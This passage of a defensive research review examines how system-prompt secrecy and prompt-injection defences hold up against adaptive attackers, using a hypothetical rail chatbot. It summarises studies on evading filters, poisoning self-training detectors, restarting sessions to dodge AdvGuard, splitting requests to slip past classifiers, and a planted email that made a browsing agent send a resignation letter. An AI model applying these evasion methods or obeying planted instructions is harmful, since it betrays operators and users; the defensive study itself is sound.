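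GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the pattern. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with spotlighting, so the defence may have helped. The test used only 80 scenarios, and results varied a lot between runs, so the real difference could be smaller. The researchers believe a larger search would break this model too, but they didn't run one.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who used only that test would have given a perfect score to spotlighting, the sandwich defence and no defence at all. When the search succeeded, it usually needed few attempts, with a median of 14 queries on Gemini with either defence.

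### Filters and hidden designs

Input filters also failed, although the search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a normal service would keep private. With that feedback, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on Gemini against three commercial or open filters.

A fourth filter, PIGuard, held the attack success rate to 71%, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that many successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate instructions. Defences that retrained the model on known attacks did no better, and one designed to stop jailbreaks failed every time.

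Another defence, MELON, depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the model first on the user's request and then on a harmless substitute, and flags a possible attack if the model tries to use the same tools both times. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. When the researchers gave the attacking program full details of the design, the rate rose to 95%, because the program wrote instructions that applied only during the first run. The 95% figure is more useful because, by Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should be judged on the assumption that attackers know how it works.

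The researchers didn't test defences in which the system plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues report that the human competitors, as a group, beat every scenario. The search program tried 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the group's advantage came from having many people with different ideas. The competitors could also watch the assistant's reasoning and tool use, which most services would hide.

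Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with a sandwich defence, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked, about the same as without the defence. The group could still win because, by the repetition formula, 1,000 independent submissions with a 0.2% success rate have an 86% chance of at least one success.

A few results appear as 0.0%, which seems to contradict the claim that people beat every scenario. Both can be true if the researchers rounded the percentages and fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked in those cases. A company might reasonably consider that good protection against a casual user, but not against a large group that shares its discoveries.

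### How far this applies to secrecy

None of these 12 tests involved asking a model to reveal its system prompt, so we can only infer that their results apply to secrecy. The inference is reasonable for defences that add instructions, because the model still processes those instructions and the attack in one sequence. The sandwich defence and the input filter in the test by Deep and colleagues also failed to protect actual secrets, which supports the inference.

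Prompt extraction may be easier to carry out than an attack through calendar text, because the developer can't separate trusted from untrusted text as clearly. An assistant that reads a calendar can treat the calendar's text purely as data, since its instructions come from the user. But a passenger's message to Northmoor is itself a request that the chatbot is supposed to answer, so telling the chatbot to ignore all instructions in the message would make the service useless.

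The developer has the exact text to block, which nobody has for a jailbreak. The contest showed that this makes filtering simpler but doesn't prevent replies that disguise the text.

### Watching the whole conversation

The strongest contrary evidence comes from AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues noticed that an attacker who keeps revising a message usually sends a series of similar ones, so they designed AdvGuard to look for such series.

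A small trained model first scores each message and can block it immediately. AdvGuard then converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and links each new message to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Once a group contains 30 linked messages, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large or closely connected. If so, another trained model examines the pattern of links to decide whether it looks like an attack or an ordinary long task, such as editing a letter. If that model detects an attack, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

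The researchers placed AdvGuard between PLeak or LeakAgent and the target model. The attack programs recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% when the model had no defence. They recovered it as an unbroken passage within a longer text in 1% to 9% of cases, compared with 37% to 95% with a sandwich defence. PromptKeeper and Prompt Obfuscation performed about as well as AdvGuard, but they need access to the prompt or the model, whereas AdvGuard needs only the user's messages.

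AdvGuard also recognised unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained it on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, doing this for each family in turn. On average it caught 99.98% of the attacks and blocked no harmless messages. This is much better evidence than a test on the attacks used in training, although all four families came from published research and all the messages were in English.

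These attackers adapted only to AdvGuard's replies. Nayan and colleagues used the published attack programs with their default settings. The programs could choose new messages based on AdvGuard's refusals, but nobody modified them to avoid sending a series of similar messages. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked. No published test has tried AdvGuard against an attacker given that kind of information.

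Such an attacker might switch between very different approaches instead of improving one, or start again before reaching 30 related messages. Nayan and colleagues argue, plausibly, that rewording messages or using several accounts would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they didn't measure by how much.

An attacker who opened a new session after 29 messages would face only the first check. That check caught at least 95% of attacks from five collections, but only 69% when the researchers mixed attacks with three sets of ordinary conversations. At 69%, about nine of the 29 messages would reach the model. The four target models were all small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019, so the tests don't show how many messages an attacker would need against a leading model in 2026.

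False alarms could also be a problem for a busy service. In the main tests, AdvGuard blocked between 0% and 3.4% of harmless messages, depending on their source. One message in ten in those tests was an attack, far more than most companies would see. Northmoor gets 10,000 harmless messages and 20 attacks a day, so at the 3.4% rate AdvGuard would block at least 17 harmless messages for every attack it stopped.

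## Studies over time: how defences age and what retraining recovers

After a defence is deployed, attackers use methods that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers have tracked how this makes jailbreak detectors, which are input filters trained to recognise jailbreaks, less effective over time. There appear to be no comparable studies of prompt extraction, so the evidence about prompt secrecy is indirect.

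The same basic mechanism should apply to extraction attacks. A detector learns from examples, but people share new attacks online, and the examples gradually stop resembling what users send. Extraction attacks also spread online, and Yang and colleagues took theirs from public collections. If Northmoor trained a filter on one of those collections and never updated it, the filter would probably miss more attacks each year.

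Filters against prompt extraction may not decline at the same speed. Jailbreaks changed partly because model makers trained their models to refuse the popular ones, so users had to find others. A company that makes little effort to stop extraction gives attackers less reason to change their methods, so its filter might last longer. An output filter may age differently because it checks the reply rather than the attack. As with Zhang and colleagues' five-word filter, the main threat may be a more capable model.

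### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compiles 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. The harmless messages came from WildChat, a record of real conversations with a public chatbot. The chatbots of 2023 are long out of date, but few collections of attacks include dates.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 were partly simulated, based on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers found 76 reusable jailbreaks in 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten of these at random. On average, half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, as a beginner might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an enthusiast might. The researchers then added a different harmful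 request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

When a detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%.

A detector that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks is far from useless, but the change matters to an attacker who keeps trying. By the repetition formula, 50 independent attempts have about a 10% chance of getting at least one jailbreak past a detector that misses 0.2%. If it misses 5.5%, the chance is about 94%. (The chatbot may still refuse a message that gets past the detector.)

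The exact size of the decline is uncertain. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the ten months, there were about 390 a month, so 5.5% is about 21 misses. Most of the data consists of the same 76 texts with different requests attached, and one or two texts that the detector didn't recognise could account for most of those misses. When the researchers repeated the training ten times, the false negative rate for the whole period averaged 4.2%, give or take two percentage points.

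Attacks may also change more slowly in the simulation than they really did. Because votes accumulate, the simulation keeps drawing old, popular attacks for months, whereas real users may have dropped them once they stopped working.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues considered it too expensive for a busy service to have people label new messages every week and retrain the detector on them, so they tried a cheaper method called self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled all of that week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers added these labelled messages to all the earlier data and trained a new detector for the following week. People had labelled only the first month of messages, or about 2,400 if the data was spread evenly over time.

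The table compares the average false negative rates.

| Detector | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A detector can improve by training on its own labels. Suppose it scores familiar jailbreaks at 0.99 and blocks anything above 0.5. A new jailbreak that borrows most of its wording from older ones might score 0.8, which is lower but still enough to label it correctly. After retraining on that example, the detector may give 0.8 to a further variation that it would have scored at 0.4 a month earlier. The method can keep up as long as each new attack resembles something the detector already recognises.

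Self-training also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week, self-training caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. At a 0.3% false positive rate, weekly self-training caught 97.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining, but self-training every two months made no difference. When retrained on human labels, the detector caught at least 99.6% in all these tests.

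Attempts to reduce computing had a similar effect. Retraining on only the half of the messages that the detector was least sure about lowered the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as not retraining. A detector built on a model a third of the size caught 94.6% with its own labels and 99.7% with human ones. The researchers ran each variation only once, so differences of half a percentage point mean little, but the gap between human labels and the detector's own is much larger.

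### When self-labelling goes wrong

If a new attack looks nothing like the old ones, the detector labels it harmless, and the next version is trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues tested how well self-training copes with a sudden change by running the updated detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. It caught 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. If those attacks had arrived during the ten months, about nine in ten would have gone into the training data labelled as harmless.

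An attacker could also cause this deliberately, which security researchers call poisoning. For example, he could send thousands of messages that the detector barely accepts, wait for it to retrain on them, and then send slightly bolder ones. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, so their results don't show how well self-training would resist poisoning.

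Another difficulty is that attacks are much rarer at Northmoor than in the study's data, where one message in six was a jailbreak. On the study's data, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 20 of the 19,650 harmless messages and nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, so about 0.5% of its "jailbreak" labels would be wrong. Northmoor receives about 70,000 harmless messages and 140 attacks a week. The same detector would flag 70 of the harmless messages and nearly all of the attacks, so a third of its "jailbreak" labels would be wrong. Retraining on those labels could teach it to block ordinary questions about trains.

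Piet and colleagues also built active monitoring, a system to find the attacks that the detector misses. It starts from messages that got a harmful answer. A language model separates the disguise from the harmful request, and the system combines that disguise with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the disguise as a jailbreak.

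This caught 40% and 59% of the two unfamiliar kinds, far more than the detector did. In the main data, it also caught about three-quarters of the missed jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. Its false positive rate was 1%, which the researchers considered too high for automatic retraining but low enough for flagging cases to a human analyst.

Northmoor could adapt the idea to detect extraction attacks by replaying a suspicious message to a copy of its chatbot that has a made-up system prompt. If the copy reveals the made-up text, the message is an extraction attack, whatever its wording. Choosing which messages to replay is the difficult part. Active monitoring starts from a harmful answer, which a moderation tool can often recognise, but a reply that discloses Northmoor's refund rules looks much like a normal reply about refunds.

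### From a few examples to an update

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for defences that learn from a few examples. It proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each class soon after it appears, instead of relying only on a defence meant to resist everything from the start. The developer uses a language model to write many variations of the few attacks seen so far, then trains a filter on them.

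A full update cycle has more steps. Someone has to notice the new attack, confirm it is real and collect examples. The developer then produces training data, including harmless messages that resemble the attack, and retrains the filter. The new version has to pass tests on the new attack, older attacks and ordinary messages before it replaces the old one.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of this cycle in a commercial guardrail, a small model that screens a larger model's messages and answers. The Chinese security company Sangfor makes the guardrail and employed several of the researchers, and nearly all the evidence comes from the company's own traffic and records.

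### What starts an update at Sangfor

The system deals with two kinds of failure. The first is a familiar harmful request in a new form, such as classical Chinese. Sangfor's security staff find these through customer reports, internal exercises, research papers and online forums, then write a description and collect at least 30 examples.

The second is a harmful subject that the guardrail was never trained on, such as advice on gambling. Customers report many of these, but the system also searches for them. It compares conversations by meaning, much as AdvGuard does, and measures each one's average distance from the ten most similar conversations in the training data. It keeps those whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the training data, and groups similar ones together. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, the security staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless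 change in what users ask about, or noise.

A person therefore confirms every update before it begins. Ming and colleagues kept this step because it makes the system harder to poison.

### The three agents

After confirmation, three programs, called agents, do the rest. The first writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, it works out rules for producing it and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. It disguises harmless requests too, so the guardrail doesn't learn to block everything in classical Chinese. For a new subject, it writes harmless examples close to the harmful ones, such as a question about how banks detect illegal payments to pair with a request for betting advice.

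The second agent checks the examples and sends faulty ones back. It then runs the current guardrail eight times on each remaining example. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. The agent keeps all the hard examples and a sample of the easy ones, in this case 50–70% of the original 4,000. Training on the hard examples alone lowered performance on two of the threats by about nine points.

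The third agent trains a new guardrail from the original base model on all the data kept so far. It scores the result using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of blocked messages that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The new version goes into use if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any older one. If its F1 is below 90 on the new threat, the first agent has to produce new data. A version that falls in between gets a second stage of training, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. After two failures, the staff take over.

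### Results from v0 to v6

Sangfor put the first version, v0, into service on 30 March 2026. The researchers reported six updates in detail. The table gives the F1 score for each threat at four points.

| Threat | v0 | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
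| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each update largely solved the problem that prompted it but did much less for later ones. Over the five updates up to v5, two of them for other disguises, the guardrail's score on requests disguised as mathematics rose only from 58.0 to 68.7. The next update raised it to 97.0.

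The starting scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of traffic, because the researchers built the tests from messages the guardrail had got wrong. The size of the gap is unclear, since v0 still caught 97% of the harmful role-play messages. Its main problem there was false alarms. It blocked 67% of the harmless role-play messages in the test, which v5 reduced to 1.7%.

The guardrail lost little of what it had learned earlier. No threat's score fell by more than 1.5 points after the update that dealt with it, probably because each version was trained on all the retained data. On six general safety tests, v6 matched or beat v0 on five and was 0.2 points worse on the other. But F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, so a small rise in blocked harmless messages could go unnoticed.

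Ming and colleagues also recreated three published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise, and v6 had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. Those test sets contain only harmful messages, so precision is always 1 and F1 overstates the share of attacks caught. Converting F1 to recall with F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is a fraction, shows that v6 caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks, up from 60%, 70% and 56% for v0. This is a real improvement against other people's versions of a known technique, but it doesn't show how the guardrail would do against an unknown technique or an attacker who studies the new version. Nasr and colleagues' search defeated models retrained on known attacks.

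Sangfor's system faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026 and handled 14 without staff taking over. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages. Extraction attackers can also switch languages. The system checks only single messages or exchanges, so it would not flag the eight refund questions that together revealed Northmoor's £80 limit.

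Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a message looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because both read like ordinary text. This kind of defence could also miss extraction attempts, since a request to summarise or reformat earlier text may look equally ordinary.

### Were the test attacks new?

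An updated defence will do well on the attacks it has just learned, so researchers have to keep some kinds of attack out of the training data to find out whether updating helps with future ones. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a filter that trains against an attacking program. The program starts with 50 methods of disguise and adds new ones until it has 200. In each round, the program looks for messages that the current filter misclassifies, and the filter then trains on them.

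The finished filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful messages across nine public collections. A filter trained once on a fixed set of attacks from the final version of the program caught 89.6%, so training in rounds helped even with the same number of examples. But the public collections contain many well-known attacks, and Qwen3Guard, the existing filter on which the finished one was based, may have been trained on similar material.

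The better evidence comes from kinds of attack that Qi and colleagues excluded from training. These got past an early version of the filter 54% of the time and past the final version 26% of the time. When the filter was trained on a fixed set of 50 disguises, they got through 49% of the time, so the growing variety of training attacks probably explains much of the improvement. Updating can therefore help a filter block some kinds of attack that were not in its training data, and it can do so more than Sangfor's results suggest.

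Training this filter on attacks alone made it block most harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The final version, which was also trained on disguised harmless messages, let 80% of these requests through. This fell to 59% when the researchers stopped disguising the harmless training messages, and to 25% when they removed those messages. The filter caught more attacks in both cases, perhaps only because it blocked more messages of every kind.

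In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that updates its records without retraining a model. It stores about 2,400 known jailbreaks, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks and about 900 harmful replies. One language-model agent compares each new message with the stored jailbreaks and summaries, and a second compares the chatbot's reply with the stored replies. The system can search for new material every week or month. If the second agent catches an attack the first missed, it adds the message to the store.

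With ChatGLM3-6B as the chatbot, the system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for the best alternative. However, it already had information about most of the attacks. The store held jailbreaks made with two of the methods in the test, and the summaries covered the papers that had introduced several of those methods. The score therefore mainly reflects how well the system detects known kinds of attack.

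Another experiment started with an empty store of jailbreaks and let the system learn only from its own second agent. The first agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. The first attacks were new to the system, but later ones came from the same families as those already in the store. Jailbreaks built from a fixed template were easy to recognise after a few examples. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite each message many times, remained much harder to recognise, and an extraction attacker who rewords every refused message works similarly.

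The store can also contain mistakes. In a test with 1,000 harmless messages, the system blocked 1.6%, including a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which resembled a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a request for a travel itinerary. That stored message came from a public collection in which Piet and colleagues found so many labelling errors that they checked and relabelled it before using it. If Northmoor loaded the collection into a filter without checking it, the filter might block passengers who want to plan a trip.

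### Extractions that nobody notices

All these methods depend on correctly identifying at least some of the new attacks. Even among jailbreaks, many go unnoticed. Chang and colleagues ran their complete system on jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from the chatbot. The first agent missed 13.7% of them. The second caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the system would not have learned from the other 84.1%.

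Extraction is probably harder to notice. A passenger who obtains Northmoor's refund rules has good reason to keep quiet, and no other customer sees the conversation. A disguised reply that gets past the output filter doesn't set off an alert either. Many of the developers who replied to Yang and colleagues were surprised that their prompts could leak, so they probably weren't checking for leaks.

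The attacks that a company notices are also a biased sample. Northmoor would mostly find extractions with obvious wording or replies that copy the prompt exactly, and retraining on those would improve the filter against attacks it already handles fairly well. Northmoor would also record unnoticed extractions as harmless messages, so a false negative rate calculated from its records could be close to zero however many prompts had leaked.

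Delay is another problem. Northmoor's filter lets through one of the 20 attacks it receives each day. Suppose the company waits for 30 examples of successful attacks before it updates the filter, as many as Sangfor requires for a new threat. Collecting them would take a month if the company noticed every successful attack, and six months if it noticed one in six. The rest of the cycle takes Sangfor's system only 16 to 24 hours, so faster retraining would barely shorten the wait.

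Updating a jailbreak detector is still useful after many successful attacks, because the update can stop the next person from getting harmful material. A system prompt, however, is no longer secret after one leak. If a passenger has posted the £80 limit online, a better filter may protect the next version of the prompt, but it can't undo the leak.

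## The cost of constant updating and the measures that avoid it

To keep its defence up to date, a company has to find new attacks, label examples of them, retrain the defence and test it again. It also pays for the computing that screens each message, and it annoys customers when it blocks harmless messages. Few operators publish these costs. The most detailed accounts, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Sangfor, concern prompt injection and jailbreaks. Defending a system prompt involves the same steps, though the costs may differ.

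### Finding new attacks

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode that lets ChatGPT read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email or a web page for the agent to read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks before outsiders use them.

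OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. The model tries an attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's private reasoning and everything it would do. The model then revises the attack and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. The model found some strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

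When this search found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post gives no costs or attack success rates. OpenAI lists computing power and access to the model's internals among its advantages over outside attackers, but still calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Northmoor has neither advantage, because it rents its model and pays for every test message.

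Anthropic paid people to look for attacks on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block jailbreaks about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that they invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

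One participant seemed to have found one, but the result came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter raised an alarm. Testing the filter alone would probably have missed this fault, so a company has to test the whole service.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic built a new system and had to repeat the search for attacks, testing it for another 1,736 hours.

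### Labelling, retraining and retesting

Before Sangfor automated its updates, its security staff found each new threat, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled examples, and engineers retrained the guardrail and redeployed it. According to Ming and colleagues, this took 40 to 90 hours per threat, spread over a few days to two weeks, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. If those are hours of staff time, the work took 120 to 360 hours a month, up to about two full-time jobs.

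The automated system needs only about two hours of human work per threat, but Sangfor had to build it first and still pays for the language models that write and check the training examples.

Anthropic reduced the labelling in another way. Its staff write a list of rules, the "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples from it. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples. This works for weapons because a person can describe the boundary fairly well. For example, high-school chemistry is permitted but purifying restricted chemicals is not. Northmoor would find its own boundary harder to describe, because a permitted answer and a forbidden one could contain almost the same sentence. Its chatbot is allowed to tell a passenger that a £90 claim needs proof, but not to disclose the instruction that contains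 this rule.

GuardrailAgent updates its records without any human work. But Chang and colleagues explain that its summaries of attack methods come only from outside sources, so the summaries can't include a method that nobody has described publicly.

Xu and colleagues point out that retraining the chatbot's own model takes computing power, expertise and good data. Defences that avoid retraining often run the model several times, or call a second one, for every message, so the company pays for extra computing with each message instead of paying for retraining in advance.

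A company has to retest its defences even when no new attack has appeared, which makes retesting easy to overlook. A defence that worked with one model may fail with the next, and a change to the system prompt can introduce a weakness. Prompts change often. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted three updates each to Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the long adaptive tests by Deep and colleagues, each 500-round run used 5,000 messages. A company that repeated one such run after each of three updates would send 15,000 messages, and someone would have to read the results.

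### Attacks left open during an update

Sangfor's staff could take up to two weeks to close each threat, and attackers could use it in the meantime. Suppose, as an illustration, that two working variants of an attack appear each week and that a company takes ten days to close each one. The average number open at any time is the arrival rate multiplied by the delay:

2/7 per day × 10 days ≈ 2.9

An attacker needs only one open variant. If variants appear at random times, all of them are closed only about 6% of the time. Cutting the delay to one day, roughly what Sangfor's automated system achieves, lowers the average number of open variants to 0.29, and the company then has none open about 75% of the time.

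The delay starts when the variant first works, which may be long before the company hears of it. If each variant goes unnoticed for 30 days, an average of 11.4 are open with the ten-day repair and 8.9 with the one-day repair. Making the repair ten times faster reduces the average by less than a quarter, so the company would do better to spend its money on noticing attacks sooner.

The formula also assumes that the staff can keep up. Two variants a week is almost nine a month, but Sangfor's team could handle three or four a month by hand, so the backlog would grow by about five every month. But retraining sometimes blocks attacks that weren't in the training data, so one update might block several variants.

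### Computing and wrongly blocked users

Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. A service that spent £100,000 a month on running its model would spend another £23,700 on filtering. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced both figures in stages. They first replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. This caught more disguised answers but used 50% more compute. They then added a filter that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. This added filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it never refuses anything.

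In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As the chatbot's model writes a reply, it calculates long lists of internal numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| System | Filtering cost compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
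|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the earlier filters. Multiplying it by 23.7% gives about 0.8% of the chatbot's computing, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

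The saving in computing is large, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

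Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the paper's comparison, the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes every message the filter flagged during a month of real traffic, some of which may have been real attacks.

Northmoor couldn't add such a probe to its rented model, because it can't see the model's internal numbers. Even Anthropic has to fit each probe to the model it guards, so a new model needs a new probe.

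AdvGuard needs only the users' messages, so it is closer to what Northmoor could install. Nayan and colleagues measured an average delay of 33 milliseconds per message, which no passenger would notice. It also wrongly flags up to 3.4% of harmless messages, which would be harder to accept. Defences written into the prompt add much less overhead. *PSM* describes its protective passage as adding essentially none in use, because all the work happens before deployment.

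A filter with a low false positive rate can still make many mistakes when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate then blocks 999 of the 999,000 harmless messages. If it also catches 90% of the attacks, it blocks 1,899 messages a day, of which about 53% are harmless. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would block about 500 harmless messages a day, and with a rate of 3.4%, about 34,000.

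Whether 999 mistakes are too many depends on what the filter protects. A company might accept them to stop 900 requests for help with a chemical weapon, but they're much harder to justify when the filter protects a prompt that gives a rail chatbot its name and friendly manner.

### Taking secrets and permissions out of the prompt

Some measures work without anyone knowing the latest attack. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for them on the centre's behalf in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

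SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is the command and which part is data. A language model doesn't separate commands from data in this way, so David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. He advises developers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

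He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. This objection applies to Northmoor's phrase list, and would still apply if Northmoor added phrases every week.

Credentials are the easiest thing to remove. The leaked prompts that contained access keys had them because the applications needed to call outside services, but the model can work without the key. If a passenger wants a map of the area around York station, the chatbot can produce a request that names the station. An ordinary program then adds the key, contacts the mapping service and returns the map. A developer only has to do this work once, because the key never enters the model's input and no present or future attack on the prompt can extract it.

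A passenger who can't get the key can still use the tool to request 10,000 maps at Northmoor's expense, so the program also needs a limit on requests per customer. The rest of the prompt is as easy to extract as before.

Permissions take more work. OWASP describes a system prompt that forbids the model to run code. An attacker extracts the prompt, learns of the rule, and uses a prompt injection to run code anyway. The application had given the model the ability to run code, and only the text of the prompt forbade it. OWASP recommends enforcing such limits in a separate system that behaves the same way every time and keeps records that staff can check.

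For Northmoor, that system is the refund server that rejects any claim above £80 without proof. The company can then also delete the £80 limit from the prompt. The chatbot would send each claim to the server and get back "approved" or "proof needed". Even a complete copy of the prompt would no longer contain the limit.

A passenger could still find the limit by making claims of different sizes. But this would now take eight recorded claims under the passenger's own name instead of eight questions to the chatbot, and the server could stop accepting claims after the third. Honest passengers would be slightly worse off, because the chatbot could no longer explain the rule in advance unless Northmoor also published it.

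The developer also has to decide whose permissions the model gets. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. So while Northmoor's chatbot is reading a complaint emailed by a stranger, it shouldn't be able to open other passengers' bookings. OWASP suggests splitting the work among several agents, each with only the access its task needs.

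Enforcement in code stops only actions that the rules forbid. The server would still allow a long run of £79 claims, which Northmoor would have to catch by looking at patterns. The chatbot can also promise a refund that the server later rejects, and a planted instruction can still get it to do something the passenger is entitled to do, such as cancel a booking. For this last problem, OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows it and to read each confirmation request before approving it.

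David C expects attackers to need several tries, so the server's records of failed tool requests can also reveal an attack in its early stages. If the chatbot requests five forbidden refunds in one conversation, Northmoor can investigate without having to recognise any phrase in the messages. These records won't reveal a passenger who only reads the prompt, because that requires no tool.

### Publishing the prompt

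A company can also give up secrecy and publish its system prompts, as Anthropic has done for its Claude apps since August 2024. According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, the company said that this would help developers and the public understand how the models work in practice. xAI published Grok's prompts in 2025 after two unauthorised changes to them. Its engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that xAI didn't protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do.

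A company that publishes its system prompt no longer has to work to keep it secret. It needs no secrecy instruction or extraction filter, and it doesn't have to test either one after an update. An attacker who extracts the prompt gets text that was already public.

Of the eight large developers that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks companies that sign it to provide the system prompt in a report on each model.

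The two companies that publish their system prompts don't publish everything. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models it gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use unpublished versions. Willison found in 2025 that the published text also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

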